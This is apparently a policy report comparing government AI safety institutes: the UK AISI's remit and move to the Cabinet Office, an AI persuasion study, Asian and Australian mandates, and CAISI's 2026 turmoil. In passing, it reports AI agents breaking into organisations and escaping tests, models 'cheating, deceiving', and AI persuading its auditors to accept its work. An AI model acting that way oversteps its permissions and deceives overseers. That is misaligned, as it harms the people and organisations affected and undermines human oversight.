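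Kyle's point about capabilities has held up well, since AISI later found that models' cyber time horizons were doubling within months. He offered no evidence about public expectations. His point about bias is only partly convincing, because a grant for a fairer recruitment tool doesn't show whether an unreleased model treats people unequally, and no other part of government had AISI's early access to such models.

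Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said that the focus had been on security from the start. The main tests that AISI reported in 2024 support these claims, because all of them concerned dangerous capabilities or safeguards. The institute formally gave up much of its remit, but it had apparently done little work in the areas it dropped.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, in comments that UKAuthority published, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias out of AISI's scope. He accepted that addressing national security risks was an essential duty, but said the UK still needed to understand how AI affects inequality, jobs and the environment. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to AISI's new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, which it saw as a turn toward military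 uses of frontier AI. It considers such uses a security risk in themselves because the systems have cyber vulnerabilities.

The new remit focused on more severe risks but didn't restrict the type of model. Fraud and child sexual abuse imagery don't require a frontier model, and Kyle told the institute to test models wherever they came from, "open or closed". He also warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users, which allowed for research on alignment and loss of control. AISI has had a security mandate since then, and only part of it concerns frontier models.

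### Cases on the line

Sexual abuse imagery is within the British remit because the crime is so serious, although offenders can make it with adapted versions of older image generators. AISI's criminal misuse team looks for ways to stop them. The police and the courts must do most of the work, and the government announced in the same month that it would make it illegal to own AI tools optimised to produce such images. A tester who makes a model produce the material may be committing a crime, so in November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised testers check whether models can produce it. A small, specialised team with legal protection makes sense for this work, and it doesn't need the people who build cyber ranges.

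Emotional dependence on chatbots is a much worse fit for a security body. An AISI survey published in December 2025 found that a third of the British adults questioned had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year, and 4% did so every day. Many popular chatbots run on frontier models, so the capability limit doesn't exclude them. But the harm builds up slowly in individual users, so a pre-release test lasting a few days can't detect it. Researchers would need to follow users for months. A security institute could justify that work by arguing that dependent users are easier to manipulate, but similar reasoning could justify studying almost anything.

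In a Westminster Brief transcript, a British minister cites powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring previously unregulated chatbots under legal requirements. Those powers don't yet amount to a rule on emotional dependence, which would first require a way to measure it. Developing one is as much a job for a research funder as for a testing team, and Canada's program already pays for some work on companion chatbots.

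Small models that cause widespread harm are the hardest case for a body whose mandate covers only frontier models. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months on cyber tasks, so an ability that one company keeps behind filters in January may be in a freely downloadable model by summer. A body that examined only the most capable models would stop monitoring that ability at about the time most criminals gained access to it.

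The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in November 2026 that open-weight models raise concerns of "different uncontrolled harms". Its inquiry heard that some models cannot be reliably recalled once they have been widely copied, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. This is a reason to test open models before release and again when people find ways to adapt them.

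But some small models don't need an evaluation at all. In his October 2026 statement to Parliament, Narayan described criminals using "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people, to humiliate and blackmail victims. What these tools do is already well known, and the remedies are criminal law and pressure on the websites and payment companies that make them profitable. Expert testers add most when nobody knows what a model can do, so that uncertainty is a better guide to what they should work on than the model's size.

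### A security institute studies persuasion

Political persuasion meets that condition, because until recently nobody knew whether AI could persuade people better than skilled humans could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Several of the researchers work at AISI, which supported the study, and others are at Oxford, Stanford and the London School of Economics.

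Researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people to persuade and 18,978 conversations. They registered their plans before collecting data, so they could not choose a flattering analysis afterwards. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on a British policy issue from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned each of them to a text chat with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or, as a control, an AI discussing something non-political. Participants didn't know whether their partner was human. After a median of 14 minutes, they rated their agreement again.

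To give the humans a strong chance of winning, the researchers ran a four-round tournament among more than 1,100 online workers to find good persuaders, and recruited debaters who included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The numbers below are points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Average shift compared with the control chat | AI's lead over them |
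|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier chats. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

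The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To find out why the AI won, the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, and it then did no better than the coached debaters. They think its advantage comes from making more factual claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted most of the difference in persuasiveness. That correlation rests on only 13 averages, so the test with the limited AI is better evidence, but it changed length and speed together and can't separate their effects.

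The number of claims mattered more than their accuracy. Participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the partner's claims were false. If audiences can't filter out false claims, accuracy will depend on the developers who train the models and the organisations that use them.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with one of 18 professional fundraisers. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person compared with the control chat, and the fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

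These effects had faded a lot when the researchers went back to participants in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, and about 30% of the participants in the policy experiments did not take part in it. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated chats add up, which matters more than the effect of a single chat for a product that people use daily.

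The participants were also paid to talk politics with a stranger for 15 minutes, which few voters would do unprompted. The study did not test speech, video or persuasion by friends. It shows that AI beats experts at one kind of persuasion under favourable conditions, but not that it can swing an election.

Some uses of this ability clearly concern a security body. Hackenburg and colleagues mention covert influence campaigns, scams, and AI systems that persuade their human auditors to accept their work. Other uses are part of ordinary politics. A lawful campaign might use a better model to beat a rival that has a stronger case, and developers could influence debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. These uses come close to questions of freedom of speech, which the institute is not supposed to focus on.

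The study stays within AISI's remit by measuring an ability without judging which opinions people should hold or who may campaign with AI. The results still help officials responsible for elections, charities or consumer protection, and AISI didn't need those officials' mandates to produce them. The researchers published their data and 24 example conversations, but an AISI policy stops them from sharing the other transcripts, partly because of the security risk that others could use transcripts labelled with results to train more persuasive models. Outsiders can therefore check the statistics but can't read most of what the AI told people.

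### Mandates in Asia and Australia

Australia's government announced its AI safety institute in November 2025 and put it inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the joint announcement by ministers Ayres and Charlton, gave it the job of evaluating new AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks. The department's *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), released under freedom of information law, shows that in December officials were still asking ministers to note their approach to setting it up.

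Australia's AI Safety Institute has a broad written mandate. Its three goals are to test new models and applications, to help regulators respond to emerging risks and harms, and to shape AI development and governance in Australia's interests. Applications include products built on older models. According to techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*, the government also wanted the institute to be able to ensure that companies follow Australian law and uphold standards of fairness and transparency. Information Age reported that it would also advise on where laws need updating. Ensuring compliance sounds like a regulator's job, but the institute's own goals give it only a supporting role in regulation.

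Ministers have emphasised the frontier more since then. In a July 2026 speech, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, called the institute "a national testing capability" and warned that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, described the speech as the most detailed public account yet of the institute's planned work, but questioned whether it would be enough to keep Australians safe. Eight months after the institute was announced, Australians still had to judge it mainly by its plans.

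Singapore, Japan and India also have mandates that extend well beyond catastrophe, although they do very different amounts of testing.

| Country | What the mandate emphasises | Testing and related work |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Models and applications, emerging harms, support for regulators | Joint tests with other countries; national testing still being built in July 2026 |
| Singapore | Testing, safe design, origin of AI-made content | Cultural bias in Asian languages; leaks of private data and fraud by agents |
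| Japan | Evaluation methods, including fairness, privacy and misinformation | Guides and evaluation software for companies; joint tests in Japanese |
| India | Research suited to Indian languages and society | Funded projects on bias and deepfake detection |

Singapore has the clearest record of testing for harms that affect its own region. In late 2024 its Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency behind the institute, invited people from nine Asian countries to try to get four language models to give culturally biased answers, in English and in their own languages. Testers in London or Washington might not recognise many of the stereotypes in those answers.

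Its institute then led a joint test in 2025 by members of the international network, including Japan and Australia. They tested two open-weight models with prompts in ten languages, on subjects such as privacy, violent crime and attempts to get round safeguards. Protections were often somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. When the network tested AI agents next, Singapore led on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cyber-attacks.

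Japan's institute has a broad list of concerns but leaves most of the testing to companies, which can use its guides and software on their own products. This costs the state little and covers many systems, but the state learns only what companies choose to tell it. India announced its institute in January 2025, and the projects its government has funded mostly produce tools for others to use. Neither country has shown that it could independently test an unreleased frontier model for dangerous abilities, and their institutes' mandates don't really require it.

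### The case for staying narrow

Good tests are slow to build and soon need replacing. If AISI spread its roughly 100 technical staff evenly over ten kinds of harm, each would get about ten people, too few to sustain its current cyber programme.

The shortage is less general than this suggests. People who can build a simulated corporate network are rare and expensive, but the persuasion study needed social scientists, who are easier to find. Money isn't a prohibitive obstacle either. The study paid the people being persuaded about £12 an hour, or roughly £50,000 in total for their time in conversation, which is less than 0.1% of AISI's yearly budget. Staff, software and professional persuaders cost more, but a modest social research team would still leave enough money for cyber testing. The main constraints are probably managers' attention and the time that developers will give to answering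 one institute's questions.

A narrow mandate also makes a body easier to hold accountable. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, MPs could ask AISI's director whether the institute had tested it, and he had to answer no. A body responsible for everything from bioweapons to workplace monitoring could point to good work in one area whenever it failed in another. Australia's institute may have this problem, because it is hard to tell from its three goals what would count as failure.

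Supporters of a narrow mandate also argue that existing authorities can deal with AI in their own fields, as Araujo and colleagues did in 2024. The UK has at least 13 regulators with remits relating to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in the UK in late 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority reminded companies that consumer law covers such products. It reported that Meta had made its contract terms fairer, a subject on which AISI would have had nothing useful to add. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* also described the Authority's joint work on these agents with the regulators of data protection, finance and communications.

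### Harm that is already happening

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded, in its report on large language models, that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. It wanted greater effort on AI's economic opportunities and on more immediate risks, including cyber-attacks, child sexual abuse material and disinformation. The committee thought a catastrophe killing thousands of people in the UK was unlikely within three years, but did not rule one out.

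The 2025 remit partly addressed the Lords committee's concerns by naming cyber-attacks and child sexual abuse. The committee's confidence that larger risks were distant now looks less justified. No such catastrophe has happened, but in 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations without being told to, which makes loss of control hard to dismiss.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed to harm people were already suffering when it called for legislation in September 2026. Its examples included sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and facial recognition in public places without consent. It argued that this harm can spread quickly and on a huge scale, and that people often don't know an AI system has affected them.

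Most of these examples are weak grounds for broadening AISI's mandate. Profiling a prisoner or recognising a face usually takes a system built for that one task, and the committee distinguishes such systems from general-purpose models. AISI's early access and cyber skills would help little with these, and a prisons inspector who knows how staff use the scores would probably find the problem sooner. The examples better support having a regulator with a broad mandate alongside a narrow testing institute.

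The committee's argument about developers is harder to answer. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, British law applies to AI mainly when an organisation uses it, so responsibility falls on users instead of designers, and regulators can't test systems before release or block them. If a general model gives worse advice to people with certain names, a thousand companies may build that flaw into their products. Each regulator would see only a few of the resulting problems, and only someone with access to the model could find the cause. AISI is the only British body with that access. It could add a standard set of bias tests to the automated checks it already runs, which would take far less work than a cyber range.

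The objection to even this small step is that bias is harder to define than a successful break-in. People disagree about whether a model should treat everyone identically or allow for existing disadvantages, and an institute that chose between these views would enter a political argument. It could avoid some of that argument by publishing the differences it measured and leaving Parliament or the equality regulator to decide which are unlawful.

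Regulators don't all share the committee's pessimism. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that the challenges AI poses to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Regulators who gave evidence in February 2026 were more worried about money, and warned that new statutory powers would not be enough without more funding and closer cooperation. If they are right, the claim that other authorities already cover societal harms describes their legal remits much better than their work.

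The government replied to the committee after the 14 November deadline. Ministers did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a legal basis for AISI, but promised to keep the current framework under review. A narrow institute was easier to defend in 2024, when the government was still promising to regulate frontier developers and could say it was dealing with other harms elsewhere. Even then, the planned law would have left a gap. A witness told the rights committee in October 2025, according to a transcript on the UK Parliament site, that the government had described the promised bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected it to do little about the effects of systems such as ChatGPT.

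Public trust is a weak argument for breadth because both sides use it. The government claimed in 2025 that a stronger security focus would raise public confidence in AI. The Commons business committee agreed in 2026 that the economy won't benefit from AI that people distrust, and it blamed the damage to trust on agents escaping from tests and getting into government systems. A stronger security focus is unlikely to reassure a woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image. Nobody seems to have measured whether security failures or harms like hers damage trust more.

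Countries without frontier developers have the best reasons to choose a broad mandate. Their institutes can test whether safeguards work in Telugu or Malay, or whether a bank's chatbot misleads customers, without needing a frontier developer's permission. They also know which harms matter locally.

Such countries could leave frontier testing to others. According to 10 Downing Street, Andy Burnham offered other countries the UK institute's expertise on 30 November 2026 to help make frontier models safe. This would let a smaller institute spend its money on local harms, but its knowledge of the worst risks would then depend on AISI's own uncertain access to those models.

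## Placement in a ministry, a standards agency or the centre of government

The host of a state AI safety body, meaning the organisation it sits inside, largely determines whether the body can hire the right people, publish its results and reach a minister. In 2026, the British Prime Minister moved AISI from a ministry to the centre of government and announced the move publicly. CAISI is still formally part of NIST, but several news reports describe White House officials taking more control of it in 2026.

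### What a host decides

The host's minister or chief executive usually appoints the head of the body and can remove that person at any time unless a law restricts removal. A director may therefore hesitate to publish something that embarrasses the minister.

State AI safety bodies often need their host institution's agreement to publish. Most have no separate legal existence, so their reports appear on the host's website and under its name. The host's review can catch mistakes, but it also gives the host a chance to block a report.

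The host's pay rules affect whom the body can recruit. AISI can pay far more than normal civil-service rates under special terms. Its 2025 job advertisements offered the most senior technical staff about £145,000, more than half of it as an allowance on top of an ordinary salary. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more at a company. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he wanted to attract them for "tours of duty", limited spells in government before they go back to industry.

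A safety body can have its own budget line or receive a share of its host's budget. Congress sets aside money for CAISI, which gives it some protection from NIST's other needs. But a separate line is also easy to freeze. CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop, while the models it tests became far more capable.

An AI safety body's access to classified information depends partly on which institution hosts it. Matt Clifford, who represented the Prime Minister at the Bletchley summit, told MPs in November 2023 that companies did not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them properly (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Testers in a civilian agency can lack the same knowledge unless the intelligence services share it. Placing them in a security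 ministry makes access easier, but they may be able to publish less.

A safety body's host also has other goals. A business ministry wants AI companies to invest, a defence ministry wants to use their models, and a department that runs public services wants to save money with them. Each has a reason to dislike a finding that a popular model is unsafe.

### AISI inside DSIT

AISI's predecessor, the 2023 taskforce, reported to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. The institute became part of DSIT, an ordinary ministry, but kept its links to Downing Street. At Bletchley, the Prime Minister obtained and announced a promise from nine leading developers to let governments test their next models before release. Clifford told MPs that the British testers had "logging-free access", which meant companies would not use the testers' inputs in later versions of a model. MPs later found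 that the institute still couldn't get some developers' models in time.

AISI also had links to other parts of government through its staff. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025. AISI works on cyber threats with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Jade Leung worked both at AISI and as the Prime Minister's adviser, which gave the institute a direct route to Downing Street while it still belonged to a ministry.

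These links last only as long as the people stay in their posts. Leung gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce. The government promised to appoint another adviser to the Prime Minister, but did not promise to choose someone from AISI.

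DSIT also had the job of promoting AI, and its minister for AI opportunities, Kanishka Narayan, answered to Parliament for AISI as well. When he gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, its chair asked him about the criticism that the government's AI plan put innovation ahead of effective regulation. Narayan replied that people too often saw innovation and safety as a trade-off, and that he was more interested in where they overlapped (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

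Safety and growth overlap as goals, since people are slow to use technology they distrust, but sometimes a ministry has to choose between them. AISI's record in DSIT doesn't show how the department would have chosen. The institute published alarming results about Mythos Preview in April 2026, but Mythos is an American product, so the results did little harm to a British minister responsible for growth. A harsh finding about a British company that the ministry was trying to help would have been a much better test.

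### AISI in the Cabinet Office

When Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, he broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services. The new AI Taskforce, which directs overall strategy, is part of a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. AISI is in the wider Cabinet Office, so it is close to the Prime Minister but not part of his staff.

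Narayan now attends cabinet but splits his time between the Cabinet Office and the new business ministry, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. He still faces the conflict between promoting AI and testing it. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that government would make more use of frontier AI to defend its own computers. In it, Narayan also asked companies not to release systems they couldn't control.

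The two policies are compatible, and pilots of the defence work helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses. But if AISI found a serious flaw in a model that the civil service had adopted, the Cabinet Office would have to interrupt its own programme or explain why it did not.

Moving a body also takes time and drives staff away. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned after the announcement that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. AISI is particularly exposed to such departures because its testers can quickly find better-paid work. Raconteur cited an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that each new department costs at least £15 million at the start and far more in lost productivity. The institute also found that later governments broke up the large merged ministries that Edward Heath created in 1970, so AISI could easily move again.

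Critics quoted in Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* feared that the government would lose its focus on AI safety. That has not happened so far. AISI was promised an additional £120 million in October, it is working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, and Burnham read part of its letter to MPs in November. But all this followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real organisations, so ministers would probably have paid attention to AISI that autumn wherever it sat.

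### CAISI in a standards agency

The Biden administration had good reasons to house what is now CAISI at NIST in 2023. NIST already employed measurement scientists, companies were used to working with it, and it had no regulatory powers to make them wary. President Biden had also just ordered it to write guidelines for testing AI. As a civilian agency, it could share CAISI's findings with the public and other researchers, which an intelligence agency rarely does.

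The choice also influenced what people thought the center was for. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that in January 2026 Kratsios told Congress CAISI should concentrate on what NIST was "really good at", meaning standards. By the July hearing, after Mythos, he was talking about hiring people to test models. Classified weapons tests fit less naturally into a standards agency than benchmark guidance does.

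FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted that Congress had never formally authorised the center. A Commerce Secretary could therefore rename it and rewrite its purpose without asking Congress, as Howard Lutnick did in 2025.

### CAISI's troubles in 2026

Some of what happened to CAISI in 2026 is on the public record, but much of the explanation comes from unnamed officials. The fullest account of the spring and early summer is *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026) covers the director's resignation in July. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information, and an Associated Press story carried by ABC News cover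 the autumn.

| 2026 | Openly reported or confirmed | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns lost the director's job after four days | The administration's feud with Anthropic, his former employer, was the reason |
| May | An announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the website | White House officials ordered its removal |
| June | A published national security memo left CAISI out of its section on AI threats | Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments |
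| July | Chris Fall, the next director, resigned after three months, as a Commerce spokesperson confirmed | – |
| August | Members of Congress asked why the assessments had stopped | – |
| October | – | The White House planned to bring over three of the center's senior officials |
| November | CAISI had no permanent head, and the head of NIST was acting director | The center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office |

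The outlets report Burns's removal as fact, and Transformer and the Wall Street Journal both attribute it to the White House. They are more careful about the motive. The Journal wrote only that some officials felt the feud was behind it.

The halt on publication was supposed to last while the administration implemented an executive order on AI that Trump had signed in early June. It was still in force in November, according to the Associated Press. CAISI has published guidance and an assessment of a Chinese model during the halt, so it mainly affects findings on particular American models, which customers and Congress would most like to read.

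The October and November reports are probably right about the general direction, because different newsrooms got similar accounts from different people. The Information cited a White House official and a senior Commerce official, and the Associated Press cited two former officials. But in Reuters' summary, three people report to both Kratsios and Cairncross, while the Associated Press described an informal arrangement with one office. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

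The Information's Commerce source said that Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, in roughly the month when Burns was removed, so the White House may not simply have taken the center from the Commerce Department. A White House official said the center's leaders were moved closer to the people making decisions because coordination with the department was poor. If that is true, the move could help, since CAISI had only a marginal part in the decisions on Mythos and Fable. It would also make it easier for the same decision-makers to tell the center what not to publish.

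### A legal basis and other possible hosts

The main attempt to settle CAISI's position is the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte and four co-sponsors introduced on 18 June 2026. The version that went to the committee, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would write the center into law and keep it in NIST under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation.

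The bill would not have saved Burns's job in 2026. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director through the head of NIST, and the text gives the director no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The director could decide whether to publish an evaluation, following NIST's normal review of publications where practicable. That would make it harder to impose a halt like the one in June, but officials who can remove the director could probably still persuade them to delay publication.

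The bill would do more for the center's influence. It would require the White House to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy and let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Fall had no such right when officials first discussed Mythos.

In return, the center could publish information from companies only with their consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned. This should make developers more open with the testers. But it could also stop the Commerce Department from acting on a danger that a developer had disclosed, depending on how courts read the word "regulate".

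The center could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. The law would expire after five years.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He withdrew the amendment after accepting that nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

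Under the bill's substitute text, the Commerce Secretary "may" study moving CAISI out of NIST, but the study would compare only places within the Commerce Department. Transformer described the bill as calling for such a study, which is stronger than the text. The Great American AI Act would also have kept the center within the department.

Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving the US AI safety body from the Department of Commerce to the Department of Energy, War (formerly Defense) or State, according to two unnamed sources who spoke to Transformer. Their reason was that Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety.

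| Possible host | What it offers | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | National security resources, and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies | It would be testing its own partners |
| War | Knowledge of military uses | It is a customer, and would keep more findings secret |
| State | Experience in diplomacy | Testing models is far from its usual work |

The drawbacks in the table are inferences from what these departments do, since nobody has published a detailed plan. Transformer called the conversations preliminary and did not expect CAISI to leave NIST soon.

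The House committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act on 25 June, but by early December the full House had apparently not voted on it. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse unless it becomes law by 3 January. The same deadline applies to a Senate bill, described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, that would also write CAISI into law at NIST.

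Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November and will take over the committees in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). That probably doesn't end the idea, because the June vote was unanimous and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment for $100 million. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a group on AI safety on 19 November. Kratsios also supported a legal basis for the center in January 2026, so the White House may not oppose one. A new bill could have a larger budget, but none of these people has publicly settled on a different host.

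### Influence, credibility and bad news

People who favour placing the body near the head of government argue that this brings influence and money. Some told the Associated Press that working closer to President Trump could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funding. AISI's experience partly supports this, but AISI already had influence while it was still part of DSIT, because one of its leaders advised the Prime Minister. In the United States, Lutnick, whose department hosted CAISI, sits in cabinet but seems to have had less say over Mythos than the president's closer advisers. A minister's standing with the leader may matter more than the department's formal position.

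There is no sign yet that closeness has brought CAISI money, since its yearly allocation was still the same in November.

People who want these bodies further from political control care more about whether outsiders believe the results. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to run these institutions. Other critics worried that officials could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened to CAISI, but the center has stopped publishing most assessments, so outsiders couldn't easily detect it.

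CAISI's history gives little support to the idea that placing a safety body in a standards agency keeps it at a distance from politics. NIST is several layers below the president and has a long reputation for neutrality, but the White House still removed the center's director within days. The center was too far from the White House to influence decisions about Mythos, yet it was not independent. This is the worst combination, and it arose mostly because no law protected the center. A host agency can protect a body from politics only if politicians respect the agency's authority or a court can enforce it.

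The worry about growth ministries has little support in either case. The Journal's unnamed sources attributed the halt on CAISI's reports to security officials who wanted more control over testing, not to Commerce Department officials worried about business. Advisers who did worry about business, such as David Sacks, warned that strict testing could slow down new models. OpenAI, which had plenty to lose from a bad report, argued for a stronger CAISI. A ministry can also routinely publish unwelcome results. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which is part of the US Department of Transportation, publishes the results of its crash tests.

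Placing a safety body in a security agency raises a different problem, because the body may share less of its work. Analysts told the Journal that CAISI was unlikely to keep sharing its findings if security agencies gained more control. After Trump chose the Director of National Intelligence to lead his AI force, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, said in an Associated Press story that treating model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Moving CAISI to the Department of War might free it from a growth mission, but the public would probably learn even less about its results.

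Comparing the UK with the US shows little about how the choice of host affects an institute. AISI has been in the Cabinet Office for only about four months. It had several times CAISI's budget long before the move, and successive British governments wanted it to succeed. CAISI went through a change of president, a quarrel between the administration and one of the main developers, and the loss of two directors. It might have had much the same year in any department. The comparison does show that an institute can have influence without being close to the head of government, and that a technical host can't guarantee an institute's independence without legal safeguards.

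Legislators can attach some safeguards to the body itself, so that they apply wherever it is placed. In November 2026 House Republicans proposed a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The board would have no regulatory powers. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, it could open an investigation only by majority vote and would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases. These rules would prevent any single official from quietly deciding what it investigated.

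The law could set similar rules for a testing institute, giving its director a fixed term and requiring it to publish a summary of each evaluation within a set time unless a named minister gave Parliament or Congress a written reason for delay. The summary could leave out anything that would help attackers. These rules would suit a body in the Cabinet Office as well as one in NIST. They would make political interference visible, but would not stop a government from cutting the institute's budget.

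## Placement in research institutes, universities and networks of agencies

Some governments have put their safety bodies outside the ministries, in agencies, laboratories or universities. Similar distance might have spared CAISI some of its troubles in 2026. It can also leave a body with little money, no access to secret information and nobody in government who is required to consider its advice.

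### Kinds of distance

An arm's-length body is a public body that the government funds but ministers don't direct from day to day. Ministers typically set its goals and budget and appoint its head, and its managers decide how to do the work. In an agency under ministerial direction, a minister can step in at any point, as the US Commerce Secretary did when he rewrote CAISI's purpose.

A public research institute is a permanent, state-funded laboratory with its own scientists and research programme. A safety body inside one is one of many departments. A university centre is further from ministers, because the university employs the staff and the state pays through grants or contracts. The state influences the centre mainly by choosing what to fund next.

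A network has no staff or budget of its own. Its members agree to cooperate but keep their own heads and priorities. The Chinese AI Safety Network is a very loose example. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues thought it had little government involvement, and could not tell whether it had contributed to the projects on its website or whether its members would have done them anyway.

### Japan's institute and its many supervisors

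Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). According to the founding announcement, relayed by the EU-Japan Centre (2024), the institute would collaborate with other ministries, including the Cabinet Office. IPA is an incorporated administrative agency, the usual Japanese form of arm's-length body. The Digital Agency has shared oversight of IPA with the economy ministry since April 2025, according to *新しい政策実装ニーズに応える公共機関の経営改革* by 俣野 (2026), an IPA executive.

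Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is much closer to central government than its host suggests. A council led by the Cabinet Office passes down government policy to the institute and receives reports on its plans and results. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, from health to defence, along with five technical organisations, according to J-AISI (2026). Akiko Murakami has directed the institute from the start while keeping an executive post at Sompo, an insurance group. She also chairs a steering committee that assesses projects.

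Funding also passes through several bodies. For one programme on AI agents and benchmarks, Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) transferred funds to the economy ministry, which passed them to IPA as a grant. IPA then hired private companies to do the work.

The institute had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists what they had produced besides the two guides of 2024: free software for testing AI systems, a framework for responding to AI incidents, and manuals for companies appointing a chief AI officer. In October 2025 the institute also signed a memorandum with Anthropic on sharing information and developing evaluation tools.

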